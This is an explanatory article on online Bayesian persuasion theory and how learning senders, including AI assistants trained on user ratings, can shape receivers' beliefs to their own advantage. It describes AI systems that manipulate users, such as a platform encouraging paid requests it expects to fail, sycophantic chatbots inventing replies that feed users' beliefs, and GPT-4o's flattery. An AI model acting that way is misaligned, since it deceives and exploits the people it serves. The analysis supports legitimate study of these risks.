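# Online persuasion theory as a model of AI systems that learn to shape human beliefs

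## What is a persuasion model, and how does an AI system fit into it?

Bayesian persuasion is a branch of economic theory about influence through information alone. One party, the sender, sees a fact that another party, the receiver, would like to know before she makes a decision. The sender cannot pay her, threaten her or change what she stands to gain, and can only decide what she learns. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) set out the standard model and showed that the sender can often benefit from this power even when the receiver reasons perfectly and knows that the sender picked the information to suit itself.

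In earlier persuasion models, the sender knows what the receiver believes and wants, and therefore the point at which she changes her mind. In later work on online Bayesian persuasion, the sender starts without this knowledge and learns by sending messages, watching what people do and adjusting. "Online" here means learning while acting, round by round, and doesn't refer to the internet. A company that retrains its chatbot on users' ratings does something that looks much like this, and several theorists now use AI systems as their motivating example. How similar the two are depends on the details of the model.

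### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, and gets a payoff of 1 for convicting the guilty or acquitting the innocent and 0 otherwise. So she convicts if she believes the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and by convention does what the sender prefers.) The defendant's guilt or innocence is the *state*, the fact that matters to the decision. The prosecutor and judge start with the same *prior*, a belief that the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3.

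The prosecutor influences the judge by designing the investigation, which includes choosing whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. The law requires him to report the result in full. Formally, an investigation is a *signalling scheme*, a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state. The prosecutor fixes the scheme before he sees the state, and the judge knows the scheme. Theorists call this *commitment*, an assumption that fits some AI systems better than others.

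If there is no investigation, the judge always acquits. If an investigation reveals everything, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions than in either case. In *Online Bayesian Persuasion*, Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues work through the best scheme, which uses two messages that amount to recommendations. The message is always "convict" when the defendant is guilty, but when the defendant is innocent it is "convict" with probability 3/7 and "acquit" with probability 4/7.

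The judge turns a message into a *posterior*, her belief after hearing it, by Bayes' rule. Write $\mu(\theta)$ for the prior probability of state $\theta$ and $\varphi(s\mid\theta)$ for the probability that the scheme sends message $s$ in that state. Then

$$\mu(\theta\mid s)=\frac{\mu(\theta)\,\varphi(s\mid\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}\mu(\theta')\,\varphi(s\mid\theta')}.$$

After the message "convict", the judge's belief in guilt is $\frac{0.3\times 1}{0.3\times 1+0.7\times 3/7} = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5$, so she convicts. After "acquit", her belief is 0, because a guilty defendant never produces that message. The "convict" message comes up 60% of the time, so the conviction rate rises from 0 to 60%, even though the judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions.

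No trick with Bayes' rule lies behind this. Posteriors must average back to the prior:

$$\sum_s \Pr(s)\,\mu(\theta\mid s)=\mu(\theta),$$

and here $0.6\times 0.5+0.4\times 0=0.3$, as it should. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is also the *only* restriction: for any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, some scheme produces it. So the prosecutor has a fixed budget of 0.3 to spread over his messages, and he wastes none of it. "Acquit" leaves the judge with a belief of zero. "Convict" leaves her with the bare minimum, because any belief above 0.5 would spend more on a conviction than a conviction costs.

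The prosecutor gains because the judge's behaviour jumps when her belief in guilt reaches 0.5. If she instead set a fine in proportion to that belief, and he wanted the largest average fine, the averaging rule would leave him nothing to gain. Messages that raised the fine would be offset, on average, by messages that lowered it.

### What the receiver gets out of it

Without messages, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. With the prosecutor's messages, she convicts 60% of defendants, half of whom are guilty, and acquits the other 40%, all of whom are innocent. She is still right 70% of the time (30% plus 40%), so the *receiver's gain*, meaning how much better she decides with the messages than without them, is zero. The messages change only the kind of mistake she makes. Out of every 100 defendants, she now convicts 30 innocent ones instead of acquitting 30 guilty ones.

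The judge would do just as well if she ignored every message. When she convicts, she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and when she acquits, she does what she would have done without the message.

The receiver does sometimes gain, however. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study a version in which the sender is an AI system, the receiver is a human, and the state is a string of bits. The human scores a point for each bit she guesses correctly, and the AI scores a point for each bit she guesses to be 1. If the bits are statistically independent, the human again gains nothing over guessing from her prior. If they are correlated, she can gain, because the AI may be unable to keep her exactly indifferent between 0 and 1 on every bit at once. They prove that her score under a scheme that is best for the AI can be at most 3/2 of what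 she would get alone, and they construct a six-bit case where the ratio reaches 39/31, about 1.26. Both figures assume that the AI picks the scheme that is best for the human among those equally good for itself, so neither guarantees her a gain.

Zero gain also depends on the judge having the right prior. *Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) drops the assumption that the sender and receiver share a prior. The sender knows how often each state occurs, while the receiver has her own belief, which may be wrong. If 30% of defendants are guilty and the judge starts with a prior of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, the formulas above give the following results.

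| Judge's prior belief in guilt | Best probability of "convict" when innocent | Convictions with that scheme | Convictions with the 3/7 scheme | Correct verdicts with the best scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1/4 | 47.5% | 0% | 82.5% |
| 0.3 | 3/7 | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 2/3 | 76.7% | 60% | 53.3% |

Without the prosecutor's messages, each of these judges would acquit everyone and be right 70% of the time. The messages make the judge who leans too far towards innocence more accurate, because she needs better evidence to convict. The judge who leans too far towards guilt ends up right much less than 70% of the time. She reasons flawlessly but starts from a mistaken premise, and a prosecutor who knows that premise can exploit it.

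The middle columns show why he would want to know it. The 3/7 scheme wins no convictions from the sceptical judge, whose belief in guilt rises only to about 0.37 after "convict". It works with the more suspicious judge, but wins about 17 fewer convictions per 100 cases than he could get.

### Repetition and regret

Online persuasion lets the sender find such things out. The game repeats for $T$ rounds, and each round runs as follows.

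1. The sender commits to a signalling scheme $\varphi_t$.
2. It observes the state for that round.
3. It draws a message from the scheme and sends it.
4. The receiver updates her belief and acts, and the sender sees the action.

The sender does not know the *receiver type*, a general term for whatever distinguishes one receiver from another. The unknown characteristic varies by paper. It is the receiver's preferences in Castiglioni and colleagues' work and her prior in Li and Lin's. In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026), the receiver has her own source of information, and the sender does not know how good it is. The feedback can vary too. Castiglioni and colleagues treat one case in which the sender learns the receiver's type after each round and a harder one in which it sees only what she did.

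The measure of success is *regret*, the sender's total payoff shortfall against a sender who knew the receivers from the start. Let $u(\varphi,k)$ be the sender's expected payoff from scheme $\varphi$ when the receiver has type $k$, and let $k_t$ be the type that turns up in round $t$. Then

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T=\max_{\varphi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(\varphi,k_t)\;-\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(\varphi_t,k_t)\right].$$

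The first term is the total payoff the best fixed scheme would have earned, chosen with hindsight. When the same receiver comes back every time, this is $T$ times the best one-round payoff. The second term is the learner's expected total payoff, averaged over any randomness in its method. Castiglioni and colleagues divide the whole expression by $T$ and call the result regret per round.

A learning method is *no-regret* if $\mathrm{Reg}_T/T$ goes to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows. The name is a little misleading, because a sender using such a method still makes mistakes and never recovers the resulting losses, though the average loss per round becomes negligible. How quickly that happens depends greatly on what the sender is allowed to see.

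This definition measures regret against the most persuasive scheme, even if that scheme withholds part of the truth. Suppose a prosecutor always reveals everything to the judge with the 0.3 prior. He gets 30 convictions per 100 trials, while the best scheme gets 60. After 1,000 trials his regret is 300 convictions, and it keeps growing at the same rate. By the theory's standard he never learns, and any no-regret method used in his place must give up full disclosure.

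That result comes from the prosecutor's objective, though, not from learning. If his payoff were 1 for each correct verdict, full disclosure would be the best scheme, and the same no-regret method would move towards it. Regret includes the receiver's interests only to the extent that the sender's payoff does.

### An AI system in the prosecutor's place

Li and Lin open with a platform that sells access to a language model and charges by the token, the small unit of text that such models read and write. A business user submits a request. The state is the platform's internal estimate of how likely it is to handle the request successfully, for example high or low confidence. The platform can encourage the user to continue and give more details, or admit that it has no reliable solution. The user then proceeds or stops. The platform earns money whenever the user proceeds. The user does best when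 he pays for tokens that solve his problem, and worst when he pays for something useless, such as a fabricated answer.

This has the same structure as the courtroom example, with "proceed" in place of "convict". Suppose, for illustration, that the platform expects to handle 30% of requests, that the user knows this, and that he proceeds whenever he thinks success is at least as likely as failure. The platform's best policy is to encourage him on every promising request and on three in seven of the hopeless ones. He pays for 60% of his requests and half of those fail, so he ends up no better off than if he had never proceeded.

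An earlier draft of the same paper defined the state as whether the request was solvable, which the platform could observe. Li and Lin later replaced this with the platform's own assessment. The change makes the example more believable, since a language model often cannot tell whether it is about to succeed. It also points to a general difficulty with treating AI systems as senders, because the theory assumes that the sender is informed.

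Other theorists have chosen different AI senders. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, list AI platforms and assistants based on language models among their senders, though their running example is an online marketplace that sends merchants fraud warnings. The marketplace sees only whether the merchant ships the order or asks for more verification, and must infer from that how much weight she gives its warnings. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, imagine a doctor who consults medical models, each of which favours good treatments but also the drugs of the firm that built or sponsored it. They take commitment literally, as fixing the weights of one version of a model and deploying it. All of these papers, like that of Yachbes and Tardos, use the AI system to motivate the mathematics and do not study a product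 in the field.

Language models also have other roles in this literature. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) uses them in place of human receivers to predict how the framing of a message shifts a person's starting belief. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) turns Kamenica and Gentzkow's framework into a benchmark of how well models persuade. Neither paper is about a deployed system that learns from the people it talks to.

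A chat assistant trained partly on its users' ratings is such a system, and it can go beside the two examples already worked through.

| In the model | Judge example | Li and Lin's platform | Chat assistant trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The prosecutor | The company selling access to a language model | The assistant together with the objective it is trained on |
| Objective | A conviction | Tokens the user pays for | A reward that counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down, among other things |
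| State | Guilt or innocence | The platform's confidence that it can handle the request | What the system has found or worked out about the question, such as a flaw in the user's plan |
| Message | The result of the investigation | Encouragement to go on, or an admission that it cannot help | The reply |
| Action | Convict or acquit | Proceed or stop | Rating the reply, writing back, following the advice |
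| Receiver type | The judge's prior and the belief at which she convicts | The user's prior belief that the request will succeed | The user's beliefs, trust in the system and liking for agreement |
| Round | One trial | One request | One reply and the reaction to it |

The action is the row where the last column fits least well. In the courtroom example, the prosecutor and the judge both care about the same action, the verdict. A chat user takes two separate actions. She presses a button under the reply, and later she may leave her job because of what it said. The training signal includes the button press, but her gain as the receiver depends on the decision about her job. An assistant could therefore become very good at getting favorable button presses while making her decision better, worse or no different, and the logs would look the same in each case.

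### An objective without an intention

The theory can apply to an AI system that has no intentions toward its users, even though it describes senders as "wanting" things. A sender in the model consists only of a payoff, which depends on the receiver's action and the state, and a scheme that scores well on it. The payoff doesn't depend directly on the receiver's beliefs. The scheme changes those beliefs because that is how it changes the receiver's action.

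In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) define AI persuasion as "a process by which AI systems alter the beliefs of their ...". They grant that persuasion between people usually involves intent, but they leave intent out of their definition because AI systems can persuade inadvertently, against their designers' plans, and because it is hard to say whether a system could count as intending anything.

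One of their examples is Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft. Its developers explicitly optimised it for the number of conversational turns per session, which reached 23, compared with an average of nine for text conversations between people. The objective did not specify what users should believe. Yet the chief executive of the company that now runs Xiaoice reported that users commonly suspect a real person is behind it, a belief that could plausibly keep a conversation going. Recommendation systems optimised for time spent on a service have the same structure.

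Burtell and Woodside's definition is wider than the persuasion model, however. It also covers the case of Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the language model LaMDA was sentient. LaMDA changed his belief, but Google had not intended it to, and nothing in Burtell and Woodside's account suggests that the system was rewarded for convincing him. A theory of senders who maximise a payoff therefore explains little about this case. Persuasion models apply to the narrower class of systems in which people's reactions feed back into what the system does next.

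### Three ways of learning from reactions

That feedback can take quite different routes, and they do not all teach the sender the same thing.

The slowest route is retraining on logged reactions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. The model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. For an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also used reactions before launch, when it tested the updated model on a small share of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use. These users liked the updated model, and OpenAI released it.

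The model was sycophantic: it flattered people and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. In the terms of the persuasion model, an objective that rewarded a reaction was enough to produce this behavior, even though OpenAI had not wanted it. Each round of learning through retraining takes a long time, since OpenAI counted five major updates in roughly the first year of GPT-4o. One set of weights also has to serve everybody, so retraining picks up how people react on the whole.

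Some companies have shortened the cycle to hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, trains its coding model Composer on live use. Cursor serves the current version to users, turns their responses into reward signals, adjusts the weights, tests for regressions and deploys the result. This loop takes about five hours. Cursor wants it short so that each version is trained on users' reactions to that same version, which the repeated persuasion game also assumes.

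Cursor's Tab feature, which suggests code as a programmer types, is an even clearer example. The suggestion is the message, and the programmer either accepts it or continues without it. Cursor takes one and a half to two hours to roll out a version and collect the data for the next training step. A model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. So it had learned, in part, when to make no suggestion, which also counts as a message in a signalling scheme.

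These examples also give a reason not to read the theory too pessimistically. Programmers can run the code, and Jackson and colleagues judge Composer partly by whether its edits remain in the user's codebase, which is fairly close to what the user wants. Judging Composer this way is more like paying a prosecutor for correct verdicts than for convictions. But this depends on the chosen signal, and somebody has to keep checking that the signal stays close to what the user wants.

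A system can also adapt with its weights frozen, because everything a user has said so far in a conversation is input to the next reply. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) formally models this. In each round, the user voices a hypothesis, drawn at random according to how strongly she believes it. A sycophantic bot then picks the reply, true or invented, that will most increase her belief in that hypothesis. The bot doesn't need a long record of experiments, since it can infer which way she leans from her last message. In the basic version, the user believes the bot is impartial and doesn't know how it chooses its replies, unlike Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, who knows exactly how the prosecutor built his case.

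Memory carries this kind of adaptation from one conversation to the next. OpenAI had been working on memory for the same April update, and later reported that users' stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. This kind of adaptation responds to one user's type, while retraining responds to the types of all users. The two can combine, because if users reward replies that suit them personally, retraining favours a model that is good at inferring a user's type from a conversation.

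## How fast can a sender learn to persuade people it does not know?

Suppose the prosecutor has just moved to the district and doesn't know what share of its defendants are guilty. The judge has sat there for years and knows that 30% are, so her prior is 0.3. *Information Design with Unknown Prior* (Li and Lin, 2024) studies a sender in the prosecutor's position. The sender knows what the receivers want but not their prior, which it learns from their actions. It doesn't have to see the state, because someone else, such as a forensic laboratory, can carry out the signalling scheme. In a case as simple as the judge's, the sender gets very close to the most persuasive scheme after a few dozen rounds.

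### Finding the judge's prior

The prosecutor again uses a scheme that always sends "convict" when the defendant is guilty, and sends it with some probability $q$ when the defendant is innocent. If $p$ is the judge's prior belief in guilt, then after "convict" her odds of guilt are

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{guilty}\mid\text{convict})}{\Pr(\text{innocent}\mid\text{convict})}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1}{q}.$$

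She convicts when these odds are at least 1, so she follows the recommendation only if her prior odds, $p/(1-p)$, are at least $q$. With a prior of 0.3, her prior odds are 3/7, or about 0.429. The prosecutor initially knows only that her prior odds are below 1, because she acquits when she has no information.

Each value of $q$ therefore tests her prior. If she convicts after hearing "convict", her prior odds are at least $q$, and if she acquits, they are below $q$. The prosecutor can run a binary search by testing the midpoint of the range still possible and keeping the half that fits her verdict.

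| Value of $q$ tested | Judge's belief in guilt after "convict" | Her verdict | Range left for her prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.462 | Acquits | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.632 | Convicts | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | 0.533 | Convicts | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 0.4375 | 0.495 | Acquits | 0.375 to 0.4375 |
| 0.40625 | 0.513 | Convicts | 0.40625 to 0.4375 |

After five verdicts, the prosecutor knows that her prior is between 0.289 and 0.304. If he uses $q = 0.40625$ from then on, he gets convictions in 58.4% of trials, compared with the 60% he could get if he knew her prior exactly.

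The prosecutor gets an answer only when the scheme sends "convict", because after "acquit" the judge acquits whatever her prior was. At the values in the table, the scheme sends "convict" in 47.5% to 65% of trials, so five answers take about nine trials on average. Over those nine trials, he loses a little over two convictions compared with using the best scheme from the start, mostly in the two tests where she hears "convict" and acquits.

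If the prosecutor expects to try many cases, he should search for longer. Twenty answers take about 34 trials and shrink the range to about a millionth. Over a million trials, he then gets roughly eight fewer convictions than the 600,000 he could have had. The judge can be a different person each time. Li and Lin assume a new receiver in every round, and the method works because all the receivers share one prior.

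When there are more than two states, their algorithm compares them in pairs. It sends a test message only in the two states it is comparing, so the receiver's choice depends only on how likely she thinks one is relative to the other. This can take longer if the two states are rare, since the sender has to wait for one of them to occur.

Halving the range ignores that one kind of error is much worse than the other. If $q$ is slightly too high, the judge acquits and the prosecutor loses the whole conviction, whereas he loses very little if it is slightly too low. For receivers with two actions, Li and Lin therefore give a more cautious method, which starts from a value the receiver accepts and climbs in small steps until she refuses. It then goes back one step and climbs again in much smaller steps. In the judge's case, the range left after each round of climbing shrinks from 0.5 to 0.125,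 then to about 0.006, then to about 0.00001. In each round, the prosecutor suffers one refusal and a series of small losses with a bounded total, and the number of rounds needed grows only like $\log\log T$, which is extremely slow.

When the receiver has only two actions, the sender's problem is the same as setting a price for buyers whose valuation the seller doesn't know. Li and Lin use a known result about pricing to show that no method with two messages can improve on $\log\log T$. With three or more actions, the best possible rate is $\log T$. In Li and Lin's hardest case, the receiver does what the sender wants only if her belief lands in a very narrow band, so overshooting is as bad for the sender as undershooting.

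The difference between these two rates matters little here, because the cautious method and plain halving each lose about eight convictions over a million trials with this judge. Li and Lin's worst-case formula gives a limit of 69 lost convictions if the prosecutor knows that guilt and innocence each have a probability of at least 0.3.

### A margin for error

The best scheme is fragile because it leaves the judge exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting. If the prosecutor rounds the right value, 3/7, up to 0.43, the judge's belief after "convict" is 0.499, just too low to convict, and the conviction rate falls from 60% to zero. When the judge has only two actions, the prosecutor can avoid this by using the highest value she has already accepted. With more actions and states there may be no such value, so the sender needs another way to turn a good estimate of the prior into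 a scheme that works.

Li and Lin call their solution robustification. For each recommendation, the sender takes the belief it was aiming for and mixes in a little of a belief at which the recommended action is clearly best. The resulting beliefs no longer average to the prior, so the sender occasionally reveals the state outright to correct the average. Finally, it replaces each revealing message with a recommendation of the receiver's best action in that state.

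In the judge's case, the prosecutor could mix 98% of the belief 0.5 with 2% of certainty that the defendant is guilty, which gives a belief of 0.51. To balance this, he reveals innocence about 2% of the time, and that message becomes "acquit". The new scheme has $q \approx 0.412$ and wins convictions in 58.8% of trials. He gets 1.2 fewer convictions per 100 trials, but the scheme works even if the judge's prior is as low as 0.292, so he can overestimate the prior by 0.008.

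The sender's loss in each round is proportional to the error it has to allow for. If it searches until the error is around $1/T$, allowing for that error adds a roughly constant amount to the regret over all $T$ rounds, and almost all of the regret comes from the search.

The receiver benefits slightly from the sender's uncertainty. With the margin, "convict" means a 51% chance of guilt instead of 50%, so she is right in 71.2% of cases instead of 70%. This benefit shrinks as the sender's estimate improves.

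### Why verdicts teach more than case records

The prosecutor could also estimate the prior by counting how many defendants turn out to be guilty, as Zu, Iyer and Xu's earlier method does, but this is much slower. After 10,000 defendants, the standard error of his estimate is still about 0.0046, while seven informative verdicts from the judge confine her prior to a range narrower than that. Halving the standard error takes four times as many defendants. Li and Lin put the regret from counting at $\sqrt{T}$ or more. At a million rounds, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000, while $\log T$ is about 14.

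One defendant's guilt is very weak evidence about the share of defendants who are guilty. The judge's verdict is more informative because it depends on how $q$ compares with a number she already knows from all her years in the district. Verdicts also reveal the judge's own belief, which is what the prosecutor needs to know if it differs from the true share.

However, this speed depends on the judge never making a mistake. Suppose she convicts by mistake in the first test, at $q = 0.5$. The prosecutor concludes that her odds are between 0.5 and 1, and searches only that range. She acquits in every later test, so he settles on 0.5 and never wins another conviction. A sender facing people who sometimes misread a message or click the wrong button would have to repeat its tests and average the results, and averaging is slow for the same reason that counting is.

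### What the sender doesn't know, and what that costs

The table compares the judge example, which is close to the easiest case, with harder ones. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so a shortfall of 0.01 per round is one conviction in every 100 trials. Each shortfall is the rate evaluated at $T$ and divided by $T$, using natural logarithms. The shortfalls omit constants, and those for $T^{3/4}$ and for $\sqrt{T}$ when the sender sees only actions also omit logarithmic factors, so they are useful for comparison but not as predictions. Castiglioni and colleagues report average regret, so their rates are multiplied by $T$ here to match the total regret reported in the other papers.

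| What the sender doesn't know | What it sees after each round | Source | Total regret grows like | Shortfall per round at 1,000 rounds | Shortfall per round at a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of several types comes next | The type | Castiglioni and colleagues | $\sqrt{T}$ | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| Which of several types comes next | Only the action | Castiglioni and colleagues | $T^{4/5}$ | 0.25 | 0.063 |
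| Which of several types comes next | Only the action | Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion* | $\sqrt{T}$ | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| A prior that all receivers share | Only the action | Li and Lin | $\log T$ | 0.007 | 0.000014 |
| The same, with two actions | Only the action | Li and Lin | $\log\log T$ | 0.002 | 0.000003 |
| The prior of one returning, impatient receiver | Only the action | Li and Lin | $\log^2 T$ | 0.048 | 0.0002 |
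| The receiver's outside source of information | The action, with the state already known | *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* | $T^{3/4}$ | 0.18 | 0.032 |

Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2024) study a sender who starts without knowing the prior or the receiver's preferences. Li and Lin class the 2024 method among those that estimate the prior from observed frequencies and have regret of at least order $\sqrt{T}$.

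The gap between $\log T$ and $\sqrt{T}$ comes largely from how varied the receivers are. If they all share one prior, the sender learns about all of them from each answer. Castiglioni and colleagues allow a different type in every round, in an order that an imagined opponent fixes in advance to make learning as hard as possible. Suppose ordinary judges convict at a belief of 0.5 and strict ones only at 0.9. With $q = 3/7$, the prosecutor gets a conviction from ordinary judges 60% of the time and never from strict ones. With $q = 1/21$, he gets one from either type 33% of the time. The first scheme is better if more than five judges in nine are ordinary, so he has to estimate how common they are, which brings back sampling error.

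For a sender that sees only actions, Castiglioni and colleagues divide the rounds into blocks. In each block the sender mostly uses the schemes that have done well, but it sets aside a few random rounds for *exploration*, where it uses a scheme to learn from the reaction rather than because the scheme currently looks best. From these rounds it estimates how often each type occurs. Bernasconi and colleagues found a method that learns faster. They describe each scheme by the payoffs it earns from the different types, such as (0.60, 0) and (0.33, 0.33) for the two schemes above, and let the algorithm choose among these lists. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can beat the resulting rate of $\sqrt{T}$.

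That improvement cut the shortfall at a million rounds from 0.063 to 0.001, ignoring constants, with no change in the receivers. A slow rate may therefore just mean that nobody has found a better method yet. It is evidence that people are hard to learn about only if there is also a proof that no method can do better. Such proofs exist for Bernasconi and colleagues' rate and for the two rates with a shared prior, but *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* shows only that its own algorithm achieves $T^{3/4}$.

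The constants can also be large. Bernasconi and colleagues derive a general bound of $16D^{3/2}\sqrt{T\log T}$ for this kind of feedback, where $D$ is the number of types. With ten types, the bound falls below $T$, the most a sender could lose, only after about four million rounds. The algorithm may do far better in practice, as the search for the judge's prior does, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

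Which rows best match an AI system depends on whom it is learning about. Retraining on everyone's ratings corresponds to the first three rows, with a mixed crowd and plenty of rounds. Adapting to one returning user is closer to the row with the returning receiver. Such a system has perhaps a thousand rounds rather than a million, but it needs fewer because it is learning about only one person.

### Receivers with other sources

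*Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* covers a case the judge example leaves out, in which people can look things up elsewhere. Its example is a marketing platform whose customers check an independent review site before they buy. The platform knows how good the product is and sees whether each customer buys it, but never learns what they read there.

Suppose the judge has a clerk who gives her a private opinion that is right 80% of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. A "guilty" opinion multiplies her odds of guilt by four, so she convicts if the prosecutor's message alone has brought her belief in guilt to at least 0.2. An "innocent" opinion divides her odds by four, so she convicts only if the message has brought her belief to at least 0.8. The prosecutor knows who is guilty, and can detect such a source by comparing how often she acquits guilty and innocent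 defendants.

| Belief after the prosecutor's message alone | Acquittals among guilty defendants | Acquittals among innocent defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 20% | 80% |
| Above 0.8 | 0% | 0% |

The judge's acquittal rates fall in two jumps, one for each opinion the clerk can give. Without the clerk, she would switch from always acquitting to always convicting at a single belief. Each jump occurs at the belief she needs to convict after hearing the corresponding opinion. The height of the jump among guilty defendants is how often the clerk gives that opinion about them, and the same holds for innocent defendants. At 0.2, for example, the acquittal rate falls by 80 percentage points among the guilty and by 20 among the innocent, because that is how often the clerk says "guilty" in each group.

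The algorithm in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* only has to search for these jumps along one line through the space of possible beliefs. With many states, that space can contain an enormous number of regions in which the receiver behaves differently, but the line has at most one jump for each message the private source can send. The algorithm finds the jumps by repeated binary search, estimates their heights, chooses a scheme with a margin for error and uses it for all the remaining rounds.

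This is much slower than finding the judge's prior, because the sender has to estimate a rate at every point it tests, where before a single verdict was enough. Opinions that are very rare, or that almost settle the matter by themselves, are especially hard to detect. Over a million rounds, $T^{3/4}$ amounts to a shortfall of 0.032 per round. The full bound multiplies this by a factor that depends on the problem. For the judge and her clerk that factor is about 7.6, which raises the shortfall to 0.24 per round, not counting the logarithmic terms.

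The judge is right more often before the prosecutor learns how the clerk works. If he doesn't know about the clerk and uses the scheme with $q = 3/7$, he gets convictions in 30% of trials and she is right 88% of the time. Once he has learned how the clerk works, his best scheme leaves her with a belief of either 0.2 or 0.8 after his message. His conviction rate rises to 43%, and her accuracy falls to 80%, which she could have achieved with the clerk alone. However long he studies the clerk, she still does better than a judge without one, who is right 70% of the time and convicts in 60% of trials.

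This method also requires the sender to know the truth in each case, because it compares people's reactions when a claim is true with their reactions when it is false. Language models often don't know the truth. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* cites a result that no-regret learning is generally impossible in a related class of games for a player who sees only the other side's actions. The paper's algorithm avoids this problem because the state is correlated with what the receiver has heard.

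### Receivers who answer strategically

The judge in the binary search gives the verdict that is best for her in the current trial. If she faces the same prosecutor for years, she can do better by misleading him. Suppose that in the second test, at $q = 0.25$, she hears "convict" and acquits. She thinks the defendant is 63% likely to be guilty, so acquitting lowers her chance of being right in that trial to 37%. But the prosecutor now concludes that her prior odds are below 0.25. If she answers honestly in every later test, he will settle on a value just under 0.25. From then on she is right about 82.5% of the time instead of 70%, and his conviction rate is 47.5% instead of 60%. Her gain in accuracy makes up for the loss from her one false answer within about three trials.

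In *Learning to Design Information*, Li and Lin protect the sender from false answers by having it react late. After each informative answer, the sender keeps its scheme unchanged for $m$ more rounds and ignores everything the receiver does in them. If the receiver values a payoff one round later at a fraction $\gamma$ of the same payoff today, she can gain at most $\gamma^{m+1}/(1-\gamma)$ from a false answer. With a long enough delay, she gains from lying only when she is almost indifferent between answers, and such a lie hardly affects the sender's estimate. The search needs about $\log T$ answers, each followed by a delay of about $\log T$ rounds, which gives the total of $\log^2 T$.

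The delay depends heavily on how patient the receiver is. To keep the receiver's gain from lying below 0.01, the sender has to wait 65 rounds after each answer if $\gamma = 0.9$, 916 rounds if $\gamma = 0.99$, and about 11,500 if $\gamma = 0.999$. No delay is long enough against a fully patient receiver, with $\gamma = 1$. Li and Lin prove that every learning method then has regret that grows in proportion to $T$ in some cases, so the average loss per round does not shrink to zero. Their proof compares the sender to a seller who does not know a buyer's valuation and so cannot both make the sale and take the buyer's whole surplus.

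The sender can also exploit the receiver's interest in future information. Li and Lin consider a strategy in which the sender keeps informing her as long as she follows every recommendation, but permanently stops once she refuses one. She may then follow a recommendation she would otherwise reject, to keep receiving information. If the sender knows her prior, it can sometimes do better this way than by repeating the best one-round scheme. A sender that does not know the prior at first can learn to do as well, again with a regret of only $\log^2 T$.

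Strategic answers protect a receiver only if she knows how the sender learns and if her answers affect what it tells her later. Both conditions are doubtful for someone using a chat assistant. When a company retrains a model on ratings from millions of people, one person's false rating has almost no effect on the replies she will get, so she has no reason to give it. Users can more easily influence a system that remembers them individually, because it adjusts its replies to each of them.

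### Does computational difficulty protect anyone?

One result in this literature looks like good news for receivers. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that no method with polynomial running time per round can be no-regret in every case of their problem, unless NP is contained in RP. Polynomial means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. RP is a class of problems that a computer can solve quickly using random choices, though it may sometimes miss a solution that exists. Most computer scientists believe that NP is not contained in RP.

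The proof starts with a sender that already knows how common each type is and only has to compute the best single scheme for the mixture. Even this problem is NP-hard. Finding a scheme whose payoff is within a fixed distance of the best is also NP-hard, for any distance less than 1. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this means that even very rough approximation is NP-hard in the worst case.

But the result limits computing time, not what the sender can learn from a given number of people. The difficulty comes from the number of states, and if that number is fixed, polynomial time is enough. In Castiglioni and colleagues' method for a sender that sees types, the number of schemes to choose from is on the order of $(nm^2+d)^d$, with $n$ types, $m$ actions and $d$ states. With ten types and two actions, this is about 1,800 for two states and more than $10^{35}$ for twenty. The number of rounds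 needed to bring the average regret down to 0.1 rises only from about 750 to about 8,200, ignoring constants. So with twenty states, a sender with unlimited computing power could learn to persuade people after observing about eleven times as many of them as with two.

The result is also about the worst case. Any fast method must fail on some problems, but these may be unlike the ones a sender meets in practice. The prosecutor in the judge example, for instance, can solve the persuasion problem with pencil and paper. A company that trains a neural network on user ratings only needs the next version to do better than the last one on its existing audience, not a guarantee for every conceivable audience.

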